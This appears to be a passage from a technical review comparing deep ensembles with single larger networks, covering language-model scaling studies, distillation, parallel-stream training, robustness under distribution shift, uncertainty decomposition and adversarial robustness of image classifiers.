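In measurements by Zamyatin and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the divergence between predictions from Monte Carlo dropout was 0.022, or 59% of the deep ensemble's 0.037, but dropout kept only 32% of the log-loss gain. Predicting how much of a deep ensemble's gain a method will keep therefore requires measuring the members' own losses as well as their disagreement.

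## Experiments with language models

A language model reads text and gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Log loss is measured in *nats* when it is calculated with natural logarithms. At a loss of 3.43 nats, the correct token typically gets a probability of about 3.2%, and lowering the loss by 0.1 nats raises that probability by about a tenth.

Several language models usually perform better than one model of the same total size when text is scarce and they train on it many times, but the single larger model usually performs better when there is plenty of fresh text.

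### Many passes through 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues looked for the lowest loss they could get from 200 million tokens of web text if computation were unlimited. With the customary weight decay of 0.1, adding passes or weights eventually made the loss worse. They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of passes for each size of model. The best weight decay for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, and the loss now fell steadily with size. For a model with *N* billion weights it was close to

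3.43 + 0.05/*N*^1.02

so 3.43 is the estimated loss of an infinitely large single model. They estimated the limits for ensembles in the same way, averaging the models' scores before converting them to probabilities:

| What grows without limit | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Size of one model | 3.43 |
| Number of 300-million-weight members, with settings tuned for one model | 3.34 |
| Number of 300-million-weight members, with settings tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 |
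| Both number and size of members | 3.17 |

The settings tuned for the ensemble use twice as many passes and half the weight decay. One member trained this way had a loss of 3.71, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size, but eight together reached 3.32. Averaging therefore removed about 0.39 nats, of which 0.14 offset the members' higher loss and 0.25 was a gain over the best single model.

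Ensemble members can also be too small. When each member had 150 million weights, the estimated loss of an infinite ensemble was higher than the 3.43 estimated for a single model as its size grows without limit.

Ensembling also did better on multiple-choice tests. An ensemble of five models with 300 million weights each answered 63.0% of the questions correctly, averaged over three benchmarks, compared with 60.7% for a single regularised model with 1.4 billion weights. The standard errors are about 0.7 percentage points. The single model had only 16 layers, fewer than the 24 of the 600-million-weight model, which may have lowered its score.

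Kim and colleagues describe the limits as rough estimates. Refitting the single-model curve with other random seeds moved its limit by at most 0.02, well below the 0.09 gap between 3.43 and 3.34. But this doesn't test whether the curves keep their shape at much larger sizes.

The gain depended on training the members separately. When Kim and colleagues trained ten models jointly, the loss was only 0.02 lower than for one model. Allen-Zhu and Li had found a similar result with image classifiers. The source of the differences between members mattered less, since changing only the order of the training text, or only the starting weights, gave most of the benefit of changing both.

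### Distilling eight models into one

In the image experiments, distillation trained a new network, the *student*, to reproduce the probabilities of trained ones, the *teachers*. Kim and colleagues used generated text instead:

1. They trained eight models with 300 million weights each.
2. They generated new text from these models without giving them a prompt. Text from the individual members worked better than text from their averaged predictions.
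3. They trained a new 300-million-weight model from scratch on a mixture of one part real text to nine parts generated text, with 16 passes through the real text.

| Model | Weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary model | 300 million | 3.57 |
| Student of one model | 300 million | 3.43 |
| Student of eight models | 300 million | 3.36 |
| The eight models averaged | 2.4 billion | 3.32 |

The student distilled from eight models kept 83% of the ensemble's gain. It also beat the estimated limit that a single model trained only on the real text would approach as its size grew.

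This counts as the gain surviving in one network, although the student has no branches or members. The student has the same design and size as the ordinary model, takes the same compute to run and makes one prediction per token, so its improvement must come from better weights. As with the image classifiers, ordinary training had evidently left some of the network's capacity unused. The student can't replace the ensemble where users need the members' disagreement as a warning of uncertainty.

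More than half of the gain doesn't require an ensemble. The student of a single model reached a loss of 3.43, which is 56% of the way from 3.57 to 3.32, although its teacher had a loss of 3.71. Using eight teachers instead of one lowered the loss by only another 0.07. Students also needed real text, since in a separate test a student trained only on generated text had a loss of 4.07. One possible explanation for the gain, from Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, is that a student combines the features its teacher learned with those it would have learned from its own starting weights. The generated text may also reduce overfitting.

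The student takes little compute to run, but training it takes a great deal. The best ordinary model processed about 3.3 billion tokens, counting repeats. The eight teachers processed about 53 billion and the student another 33 billion, so the whole procedure took about 26 times as much training, not counting the compute used to generate the text.

Another way to get a single network is to average the members' weights. Averaging models trained from separate starts reduced accuracy on the three benchmarks to about 35%, close to guessing, but it worked well when all the members started from the same trained model. Kim and colleagues took Llama 3.2 3B, an open model with three billion weights, and trained eight copies further on four billion tokens of mathematical text. One copy scored 35.8% on three mathematics benchmarks, the average of the eight copies' predictions scored 40.6%, and a single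 network with the averaged weights scored 41.3%. That network's gain over one copy was 116% of the ensemble's, and it takes only as much compute to run as one model.

### Training without weight decay

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, also compared several models with one larger model on reused text, training for up to 40 passes through 100 million tokens. The average of four models had a loss 0.16 nats per token lower than that of one model twice as wide. They repeated the comparison with members of six sizes, against wider or deeper single models, and the advantage ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 nats per token.

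The ensemble and the wide model have the same number of weights only if one excludes the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back. Without those layers, each of the four members has 85 million weights and the wide model has 340 million. The layers add about 77 million weights to each member and about 154 million to the wide model, bringing the totals to about 649 million for the ensemble and 494 million for the wide model. The difference explains little of the result, since the paper's scaling law suggests that 31% more weights would lower a single model's loss by only about 0.02.

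The lack of weight decay matters more. Yang and colleagues trained all these models without it and controlled overfitting only by choosing the best checkpoint. Kim and colleagues found that larger models need stronger weight decay, so leaving it out probably put the wide model at a disadvantage.

With tuned weight decay, an ensemble of four 300-million-weight models from Kim and colleagues reached about 3.37, and their formula gives 3.47 for one model with 1.2 billion weights. The ensemble's advantage is then 0.10 instead of 0.16. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different designs and amounts of text, but it suggests that missing regularisation accounts for some of the advantage, but not all of it.

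To explain why averaging helps more as training continues, Yang and colleagues analysed random-feature models with squared error. They split the error into a part that the members share and a part specific to each model. Let *S* be the expected squared error of one member, and *C* the expected product of two members' errors on the same input. The squared error of an ensemble of *K* members is then

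*C* + (*S* − *C*)/*K*

This has the same form as the correlation formula, but the shared part, *C*, also includes errors due to the models' limited size and to the particular examples they all trained on.

Suppose that *S* is 1.0 and *C* is 0.6, so the error is 1.0 for one model and 0.70 for an ensemble of four. If further training passes raise *S* to 1.2 but lower *C* to 0.5, the single model's error rises, while the ensemble's falls slightly to 0.675. In the paper's theory, when each model has as many features as there are training examples, *S* keeps growing late in training but *C* stays bounded. The language models behaved similarly. According to the paper's fitted curve, the best stopping point for an ensemble of four came after about 1.45 times as many passes as for one model.

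An appendix describes a simulation with random-feature models, not language models, trained on 256 examples. At large computing budgets, the widest single model, with 4,096 features, had a lower error than ensembles of up to 32 models with 256 features each, even though the largest ensemble had twice as many features in total. Single models overfit most when their width equals the number of examples, as it did for the models in these ensembles. Averaging several of the widest models reduced the error further. The simulation agrees with the no-free-lunch theorem and shows that the result of a comparison can reverse when the single model is allowed to become much wider.

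### Several models from one training budget

Training every member from scratch repeats a lot of work. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) instead took many members from a few training runs. They trained a model with 1.8 billion weights, again on 100 million tokens of text, and compared methods by the total number of passes through the data, summed over all runs.

The baseline was an average of eight models trained separately for 32 passes each, or 256 in total. For q0, Mandal and colleagues trained two models for 128 passes each and saved a copy of each model every two passes. The method has three parts:

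- The learning rate rises at the start of each two-pass cycle and falls before the next copy is saved. Weight decay does the opposite.
- After the first few cycles, each new copy also learns to match the probabilities of the previous one.
- A short fit on held-out text gives each copy a weight in the average. Some copies that predict poorly by themselves receive large weights because they correct errors the others share.

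After 256 passes, q0 reached a loss of 3.003, compared with 3.048 for the eight separate models. It matched their loss after about 56 passes, or 67 when limited to eight members. Without distillation between copies, the loss was 3.028, so distillation accounts for more than half of the improvement over the separate models. Distillation made successive copies more alike but also better individually, and the second effect was stronger.

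The separate models had neither distillation nor fitted weights, so the result doesn't show that copies from one run make better ensemble members than separate models. Applying both methods to the separate models would make the comparison fairer.

With very little training, dividing the budget did harm:

| Use of four passes | Loss |
|---|---|
| One model | 3.365 |
| Average of two models, two passes each | 3.501 |
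| Average of four models, one pass each | 3.687 |
| One model, with four copies saved during the last pass and averaged | 3.326 |

Each separate model has to learn the basic patterns of language again, and one or two passes aren't enough to finish. Saving copies near the end of a run avoids this repetition. The best number of separate runs rose slowly as total passes increased, from one at up to about 128 passes to two at up to about 256.

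q0 reduces the cost of training but not of prediction, because every saved copy in the ensemble has to process the text. Mandal and colleagues suggest distilling the ensemble into one model but did not try it.

### Larger models trained on plentiful text

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied models trained with much less repetition, including several open families and small models of their own that read text one byte at a time. At matched totals, most ensembles still had a higher loss than the larger single model, but the gap generally shrank as the models grew. For example, they trained byte-level models of several sizes on the same 8.5 billion bytes:

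| Three members averaged | Loss (nats per byte) | One model | Loss (nats per byte) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 million weights in total | 0.918 | 21 million weights | 0.859 | 0.058 |
| 152 million weights in total | 0.795 | 170 million weights | 0.764 | 0.031 |

In each row, the single model has slightly more weights than the three ensemble members combined. For the 152-million-weight ensemble, the losses of the members and of their average are interpolated between two points in training.

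The ensemble beats the larger model when its spread exceeds the difference between the members' mean loss and the larger model's loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues turned this into a prediction with two power laws. As a model's number of weights *N* grows, the part of its loss that depends on size falls as *aN*^−α, and the spread that averaging many members can remove falls as *cN*^−γ. The constants *a*, *c*, α and γ come from fits to trained models. An ensemble of *K* members with *N* weights each then beats one model with *KN* weights, trained on the same text, when

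*c*(1 − 1/*K*)*N*^−γ > *a*(1 − *K*^−α)*N*^−α

The left side is the gain from averaging and the right side is the gain from making one model *K* times larger. If α is greater than γ, the right side falls faster, and the ensemble wins once

*N* > [*a*(1 − *K*^−α) / (*c*(1 − 1/*K*))]^(1/(α − γ))

This requires both laws to remain true up to the size where the ensemble overtakes, and the spread to depend little on the amount of text. The first condition is an extrapolation. There is some evidence for the second, since the spread changed little with more text after an early phase of training. The two laws can't both hold at every size, because the spread would eventually exceed the loss that any model could remove.

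The predicted crossover is extremely uncertain because α and γ are close. For Pythia, an open family of language models, the fitted values are α = 0.191 and γ = 0.138, so the exponent 1/(α − γ) is about 19. A 10% change in *a*/*c* therefore changes the crossover by a factor of about six. The crossover also depends on the loss of a perfect model, which is unknown. Over a plausible range for that loss, the predicted crossover for two Pythia models lies between 2.9 trillion and 1,600 trillion weights per member. The evidence supports a shrinking gap much better than it supports any particular crossover size.

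On specialised text such as chess games, chemical formulas, music and computer-checked proofs, the spread was sometimes several times larger, and some ensembles already beat the larger model.

### Members that share their early training

Members can also share the first part of their training. With *late branching*, one model trains normally until a chosen point, and copies then continue separately with the remaining text in different orders. If the branches separate after an amount of training *b* out of a total *T*, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that

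share of the spread lost ≈ 0.857 × (*b*/*T*)^0.445

compared with training both models separately from the start. For branching halfway, *b*/*T* is 0.5. Since 0.5^0.445 is 0.735, the lost share is 0.857 × 0.735 = 0.63, or 63%. The law gives these results for a pair:

| Training in common | Spread lost | Training computation saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | 0.25% |
| 12.5% | 34% | 6% |
| 50% | 63% | 25% |
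| 90% | 82% | 45% |

Even a short shared start reduces disagreement somewhat. The experiments covered shared fractions from 0.5% to 62.5%, so the last row is an extrapolation. The law must fail near 100%, where it predicts a loss of 86%, because the members would be identical and the loss would be 100%. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained only one parent model at each size, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other designs.

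Low-rank adapters further reduce the number of weights each member adds, because members share the trained network and each needs only its own adapters. An adapter leaves a trained weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and only *B* and *A* are trained. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, an adapter of rank 8 has 2 × 8 × 1,024 = 16,384 weights, or 1.6% of the number in *W*.

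Starting from a model that had completed 62.5% of its training, pairs of full copies kept 25% to 38% of the spread of separate models. Pairs of adapters kept only 9% to 18%, between a quarter and half as much as the full copies. They also had a higher loss after averaging than a single full copy whose weights all continued to train. Limited rank may not explain the whole difference, because the adapters used a different training setup and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues chose the adapters' learning rate on the smallest model.

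They also tried to restore the lost disagreement by training one branch as usual and the other to minimise the loss of their combined prediction, as in the joint training described earlier. The spread became 2.3 to 2.7 times as large, but the members' mean loss rose by 93% to 106% of the added spread. In the smallest model, the combined loss was 1.535 bits per byte for ordinary late branching, 1.534 with the combined objective and 1.512 for separate models. Across four model sizes, the combined objective produced no consistent improvement, and it made every ensemble worse when the branches' probabilities were averaged directly.

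### Parallel streams through shared weights

In *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models*, Chen, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained language models from the start to make several predictions with the same weights. Their method, ParScale, processes the same text in several parallel *streams*. Each stream has its own set of learned numbers, called a prefix, in every attention layer. A small extra network sets how much each stream counts in the final prediction. Each stream adds about 0.2% to the number of weights.

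Chen and colleagues first derived how the gain depends on the correlation between streams. Let *E* be the loss of a perfect model, (*A*/*N*)^α the additional loss of one stream with *N* weights, and *r* the correlation between two streams' relative errors. For an equal average of *K* streams,

loss = *E* + (*A*/*N*)^α × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*K*)

This is the correlation formula applied to log loss, so extra streams help only if their errors differ. Like the original formula, it assumes that the errors average out to zero, but it also requires them to be small.

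Chen and colleagues couldn't predict *r* and fitted a different law to models with 0.5 to 4.4 billion weights and one to eight streams:

loss = *E* + (*A* / (*N*(1 + *h* ln *K*)))^α

The constant *h* was 0.39 for computer code and 0.33 for general text. Since ln 8 is 2.08, using eight streams reduces the loss about as much as multiplying the number of weights by 1.8 for code and 1.7 for general text.

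The 0.5-billion-weight model trained on code had measured losses of 1.152 with one stream, 1.128 with two, 1.115 with four and 1.102 with eight. If *r* stayed constant, the gain from eight streams would be 1.75 times the gain from two, but the measured ratio was 2.06. Joint training may make the streams complement one another more as their number grows, but Chen and colleagues did not directly measure how much the streams disagreed.

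Early in training, the network sometimes gave nearly all the weight to a few streams, so the prefixes of the others stopped learning, a problem familiar from joint training. Setting a minimum weight for every stream prevented this. The method of distinguishing the streams mattered little, since small low-rank adapters gave almost the same loss as prefixes.

Using eight streams also raised a 1.6-billion-weight model's average benchmark score from 33.9% to 39.1% on code and from 53.1% to 55.7% on general tasks. An ordinary model with 4.4 billion weights scored 39.2% on code, and one with 2.8 billion scored 55.2% on general tasks.

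These gains require much more computation. Eight streams need about eight times as many operations per token, while an ordinary model with 1.8 times as many weights needs roughly 1.8 times as many. The design is more attractive when memory is scarce. When a processor generates text for one user, it spends much of its time fetching weights, and all the streams can use the same fetched weights. Chen and colleagues estimate that eight streams here add 1/22 as much memory and one sixth as much delay as a larger model with the same loss. The delay advantage shrinks when the processor serves many requests together.

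Adding the streams late reduces the computation needed for training. Chen and colleagues trained a model with 1.8 billion weights normally on one trillion tokens, then used eight streams for another 20 billion. This took about 14% more computation than ordinary training on the same text. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 28.7% with one stream to 38.4% with eight.

ParScale shows that more computation through the same weights can improve a single network. Its experiments did not include an ensemble of separately trained models, so they do not show what share of a deep ensemble's gain the method keeps.

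### Why the results differ

| Study | Reuse of text | Regularisation | What was matched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Many passes | Weight decay tuned for each size | Total weights, approximately | Several models win if each is large enough |
| Yang and colleagues | Up to 40 passes | Early stopping only | Weights outside the token layers, and training computation | Four models win by 0.12 to 0.20 nats |
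| Mandal and colleagues | Up to 128 passes per run at 256 in total | Strong | Total passes | Many copies from two runs beat eight separate models |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Much less repetition | Varies by model family | Total weights or training computation | One larger model usually wins, by less as size grows |
| Chen and colleagues | None in the main tests | Same settings for all sizes | Weights, but not computation | Eight streams resemble 1.7 to 1.8 times the weights |

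Repeated training on the same text probably explains most of the difference between the first two studies and the work by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues. Models trained this way memorise the text differently, and averaging removes many of the resulting errors. Yang and colleagues measured this directly with 20 million tokens and found that the loss averaging could remove hardly changed over the first six or seven passes, then grew about tenfold by the fortieth. When text is plentiful, models memorise less, and more of the remaining error comes from limits shared by models of the same size, which a larger model reduces but averaging small models does not.

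Strong weight decay helps large models most on reused text, so leaving it out increases the advantage of several smaller models over a single large one. This can't explain the whole advantage, which remained when Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay for every model size.

The result of a close comparison can depend on whether the models are matched by size and training text or by training computation. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues took two models with 371 million weights each and compared their average with one model of 759 million weights trained on the same text. The pair did better by 0.0056 nats per byte. But it only tied with a 598-million-weight model that had been trained on more text with the same computation as the pair. None of these models had finished its planned training, so fully trained models might give a different result. Still, where more text is available, a fair comparison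 has to let the single model train on it.

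## Robustness: comparisons across many trained models

Most of the comparisons so far tested models on data much like their training data. Many people choose ensembles because they expect them to be more *robust*, a word with three meanings in this literature:

- Accuracy under distribution shift: how often the model is still right on shifted data.
- Trustworthy probabilities on unfamiliar data: whether the model's confidence falls when its predictions get worse, or when an input belongs to none of the classes it was trained on.
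- Resistance to deliberately altered inputs: whether the model withstands small changes that someone has chosen to cause a mistake.

When the test data differ from the training data, deep ensembles are usually more accurate than their individual members and predict better probabilities, but a larger single network with the same accuracy on ordinary test data seems to do about as well. Simply averaging the members' predictions gives almost no protection against inputs deliberately altered to cause errors.

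### Where the belief comes from

Much of the deep ensemble's reputation for robustness goes back to Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, then tested several methods on 80 corrupted versions of each test set: 16 types of corruption at five levels of severity. The deep ensemble had ten networks, and Monte Carlo dropout averaged 128 predictions. These are medians over the corrupted versions:

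| | One network | One network with temperature scaling | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, log loss | 1.120 | 0.871 | 0.771 | 0.653 |
| CIFAR-10, calibration error | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet, log loss | 2.912 | 2.837 | 3.046 | 2.446 |
| ImageNet, calibration error | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |

Dropout kept 75% of the deep ensemble's log-loss gain on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it did worse than one ordinary network. Temperature scaling alone achieved 53% of the gain on CIFAR-10 and 16% on ImageNet. The temperature was fitted on clean images and worked less well on heavily corrupted ones. At the upper quartile of the CIFAR-10 results, temperature scaling had a calibration error of 0.180, compared with 0.110 for the ensemble.

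Ensembles also did best at sorting newsgroup messages and at identifying bacteria from DNA. But when the DNA test included unknown bacteria, even the best method was right in fewer than 65% of the cases where its confidence was at least 90%. In a test on advertising clicks, dropout gave better probabilities than the ensemble once more than 60% of the categorical entries were randomly replaced.

Ovadia and colleagues checked whether size alone could explain the ensemble's lead by doubling the width of the single network. The wider network was neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium to strong corruption. But doubling the width only multiplies the number of weights by about four, while the ensemble had ten times as many. A better control would be a single network that matches the ensemble on ordinary images.

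### Effective robustness

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) made that comparison across hundreds of models. The comparison relies on an earlier finding that a network's accuracy on ordinary test data closely predicts its accuracy on shifted data. A model has *effective robustness* if its accuracy on shifted data is above what its ordinary test accuracy predicts.

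Suppose that single networks with 94% ordinary accuracy typically score 86% on shifted images, and those with 95% score 87%. If averaging raises ordinary accuracy from 94% to 95% and shifted accuracy from 86% to 87%, the ensemble is more accurate under shift than its members, but its effective robustness is zero. If its shifted accuracy were 89% instead, its effective robustness would be two percentage points.

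Abe and colleagues collected 137 existing CIFAR-10 networks of 32 designs and 78 existing ImageNet networks, each of a different design. They added five copies each of ten designs for CIFAR-10 and three designs for ImageNet. They formed each deep ensemble by averaging the predictions of four of the five copies of a design. They also formed mixed ensembles by drawing four networks at random from groups with similar accuracy.

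The shifted data included CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which contain new images collected by the original datasets' procedures. It also included corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and CINIC-10, which has the same classes as CIFAR-10 but takes its shifted images from ImageNet.

Deep ensembles followed the same trend as single networks and so showed no effective robustness in accuracy. On ImageNetV2, a straight line explained about 99% of the variation in error for both kinds of model. On CINIC-10, it explained 88% for single networks and 85% for ensembles. Mixing designs did not help. The results for log loss and the Brier score were similar.

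Four averaged ResNet-18s scored 94.26% on CIFAR-10 and 86.10% on CIFAR-10.1. A single wider network, WideResNet-18-4, scored almost the same, with 94.28% and 86.26%.

The evidence on calibration is weaker. Expected calibration error on ordinary images hardly predicted calibration error on shifted ones, so there was no clear trend against which to measure effective robustness. On CIFAR-10.1, though, ensembles had somewhat lower calibration error than single networks that were similarly calibrated on ordinary images. Abe and colleagues also used a squared version of the measure, but on ImageNet the trend explained only about 11% of the variation, so we learn little about ensembles from finding them close to it.

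Failing to detect a difference between the trends for single networks and ensembles also doesn't prove that they are identical. For error on CINIC-10, the fitted slope was 0.029 (standard error 0.006) for single networks and 0.039 (standard error 0.002) for ensembles. The regression figures for CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10 are identical to the last digit, so one of those tables probably contains a copying error. Under the strongest corruptions, even the results for single networks deviated from a straight line, although they still overlapped heavily with those for ensembles.

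### Single-model ensembles on the same trend

The appendix to *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* extends the comparison to 18 single-model ensembles. Twelve were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, two with dropout and ten with MIMO. The other six were WideResNet-28s trained on CIFAR-10, three with dropout and three with MIMO. All 18 followed the trend for ordinary networks.

The main text also lists BatchEnsemble among the methods tested, but the appendix's model counts include no BatchEnsemble models, so evidence of its robustness must come from other studies. Zamyatin and colleagues found that it performed similarly to a single network on heavily corrupted images.

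If single-model ensembles follow the trend, one that gains little accuracy on ordinary data should also gain little under shift. The share of a deep ensemble's gain that it keeps can still differ between ordinary and shifted data, because when the gains are small, even a small deviation from the trend can change that share noticeably. For example, the wide Packed-Ensemble described earlier kept a smaller share of the accuracy gain on ImageNet-R than on ordinary ImageNet images.

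### Disagreement and the members' own uncertainty

Disagreement is often treated as a warning that an input is unfamiliar. Abe and colleagues tested whether it adds anything to the warning that the members' own probabilities already give. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as one minus the sum of its squared probabilities, which is zero when one label gets all the probability. An ensemble's uncertainty then splits exactly into two parts:

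ensemble's uncertainty = members' mean uncertainty + variance between members

Suppose one member gives two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives each label 0.5. Their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.34. The average prediction is 0.7 and 0.3, and its uncertainty is 0.42, which is 0.08 more than that mean. The difference is the variance between the members, summed over the two labels.

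As earlier studies had found, members disagreed more on shifted images, but each member was also less certain on them. Abe and colleagues therefore compared ordinary and shifted images on which the members had the same mean uncertainty. If disagreement gave extra information about the shift, it should still have been higher on the shifted images.

For 13 designs, the differences were mostly a few percent or too small to distinguish from chance. There were exceptions, such as a DenseNet-169 on images with the strongest random noise, but they didn't recur consistently across designs or datasets. Disagreement rises under shift mainly because shifted data contain more images on which each member is already uncertain.

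This need not be true of every kind of model. Abe and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can calculate its uncertainty exactly, to 25 points between 0 and 5. Between −5 and 0, where it had no data, its variance was much higher than at points between 0 and 5 with the same level of random noise.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026), a more recent theoretical paper, also questions the use of disagreement between models as a measure of missing knowledge. It argues that when the training data leave part of a model undetermined, disagreement there reflects the random starting weights. In the case it analyses, doubling the scale of those weights quadruples the variance, although the models have learned nothing different from the data.

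The opposite problem arises when members agree where they should be uncertain. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examines networks for data whose items are linked. Separately trained members made very similar predictions even under distribution shift, when their errors grew. Averaging their predictions improved log loss by less than 3%.

### Gains from averaging and gains from size

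Abe and colleagues then asked whether averaging several networks and using one larger network improve predictions on the same images. For each image, they measured how much an ensemble of four ResNet-18s and one WideResNet-18-4 each improved the Brier score over a single ResNet-18. The ensemble and the WideResNet had the same overall Brier scores, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1.

The improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on CIFAR-10.1. With a VGG-11 as the starting point, the correlations were lower, at 0.62 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on CINIC-10.

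Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because both improvements are measured from the same starting network. If that network does unusually badly on an image, almost any replacement will improve on it. To allow for this, Abe and colleagues also compared the improvements from two single networks and from two ensembles with similar performance. They found no significant difference between these patterns and the pattern for an ensemble and a large network, so the gains from averaging and from size were about as alike as the gains from two models of the same kind.

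The variance between members equals the gain in Brier score from averaging, so the correlation suggests that disagreement largely shows where a larger network would do better. This agrees with what Dern and colleagues proved for random-feature models.

### What these comparisons leave open

A single network that performs as well as an ensemble may need more or fewer weights than the ensemble, and Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training such a network is not always straightforward. They still consider ensembling a reliable way to improve performance. Because they match models by performance rather than size, their results are compatible with experiments in which several thin networks outperform one wide network of the same total size.

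The existing networks differed in design and training as well as in size. A trend across them can therefore predict how a typical network with a given ordinary accuracy will perform under shift, but it can't show what would happen if one particular network became wider. Extra width doesn't always improve results, as the doubled network of Ovadia and colleagues showed. All these models were image classifiers, so the trend may not hold for text or tabular data.

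A method can gain on unfamiliar data by giving up some performance on familiar data, so a single-model ensemble needs testing on both. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) compared deep ensembles with ensembles of Bayesian networks, in which each member is a probability distribution over weights. Once the ensembles were large enough, the deep ensembles consistently did better on familiar data, while the Bayesian ones did better on unfamiliar data.

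### Large networks as hidden ensembles

Kirsch's *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) suggests that large networks resemble ensembles because a wide network may already contain many partial predictors and average them internally. Separate copies of such a network would then disagree less, just as averages vary less than the individual values behind them.

Suppose we train 40 networks whose predictions vary independently around a common mean, and divide them into four groups of ten. The average prediction of each group has a tenth of the variance of a single network's prediction, so an ensemble with the four groups as its members has far less disagreement than an ensemble of four single networks. Yet averaging the four groups gives exactly the same prediction as averaging all 40 networks. The groups disagree less because most of the averaging has already happened inside them.

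Kirsch showed that disagreement shrinks in explicit ensembles of ensembles and found a similar decline as networks became wider. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) describes these experiments as consistent with the hypothesis that wide networks work by averaging. The experiments don't prove it, because other causes could also make copies of a wide network more alike.

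Kirsch also tried the reverse, extracting several predictors from one large trained model, and reported that this recovered some of the missing disagreement, as would be expected if the model contained a hidden ensemble. But inaccurate predictors can also disagree, so the accuracy of the extracted predictors matters too.

If the hypothesis is right, splitting a very wide network into explicit members may add little, because the network already has much of the benefit of averaging. This would fit Lobacheva and colleagues' finding that very wide networks gained less from averaging.

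Christensen and colleagues give another reason for disagreement to shrink, one that doesn't depend on hidden members. They measure uncertainty by *entropy*, which is zero when a prediction is certain and highest when all labels are equally likely. The entropy of the average prediction is the members' mean entropy plus their Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much they disagree. When members are very confident, disagreement can contribute only a limited part of the total.

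For example, suppose four of five members are certain of one label, and the fifth gives it 99% and another label 1%. The members' mean entropy is 0.0112 and their divergence is 0.0032, so disagreement makes up 22% of the total entropy. If the fifth member gives the other label only 0.1%, the share falls to 17%. Christensen and colleagues argue that no five predictions with the same total entropy could disagree more. They prove this for two labels and support it with simulations for more than two.

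Larger networks tend to be more confident, which lowers the share. Adding members relaxes the limit, because the constrained region covers only cases where the members' mean entropy is below log 2 divided by the number of members. This threshold is 0.139 for five members and 0.069 for ten.

Christensen and colleagues tested this with EfficientNets of 4 to 41 million weights. They withheld three classes of CIFAR-10 and of handwritten digits from training, then measured how well the models recognised images from those classes as unfamiliar. As the networks grew, disagreement fell to about 20% of total uncertainty, but detection improved. The members' own uncertainty was often a better indicator of unfamiliar images than their disagreement. Lower disagreement in a larger network therefore does not necessarily mean it is less reliable.

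Disagreement also shrinks as language models grow, though slowly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that it scales as the number of weights raised to a power between −0.08 and −0.20, so it is 17% to 37% lower in a model ten times as large. Because disagreement falls more slowly than the error that extra size removes, they tentatively predict that ensembles will eventually overtake larger models.

### Deliberately altered inputs

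Averaging gives little protection against an attacker who can search for a change to the image that misleads most members at once, or misleads one member so strongly that it dominates the average. In the usual test, the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, found that the accuracy of ten averaged ResNet-18s fell to about 0% under these conditions.

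One proposed single-model ensemble uses different layers of a network as its members, each with its own small classifier. When an image was altered to mislead the final layer of a ResNet-152, most earlier layers still gave the right label. Changes aimed at the early layers had little effect on the middle and late ones. The layers can therefore make different mistakes even though the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

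Their network also receives each image at four resolutions, with random noise and small shifts. To combine the layers' scores, it first adjusts them so that no single layer or label can dominate. It then uses the third-highest score among the layers for each label, rather than the average, so one layer with an extreme score can't decide the result.

Their original tests, on 128 to 512 images, gave these accuracies on altered images:

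| Design | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One network with several resolutions | 41 | 25 |
| The same network with its layers combined | 53 | 46 |
| Three such self-ensembles combined | 72 | 48 |

These results matched or exceeded those of the best specialised methods, without the usual training on altered images. But Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that the random noise and the combination rule had kept the standard test from finding many harmful changes that could still fool the model. With a more suitable test, accuracy on altered images fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

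These are corrected figures. The first version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that a programming error had allowed changes up to 20 times the limit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error and repeated the tests within the limit.

Fort also reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that combined all 54 layers. Zhang and colleagues tested the publicly released version, so the two results don't directly conflict. Both are well above the near-zero accuracy of plain averaging but far below the original figures.

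Some of the remaining failures may be partly due to the test. Fort showed a lecture audience two altered images and a short list of labels, and the audience mostly chose the same wrong labels as the model. Two images are too few to show how often this happens.

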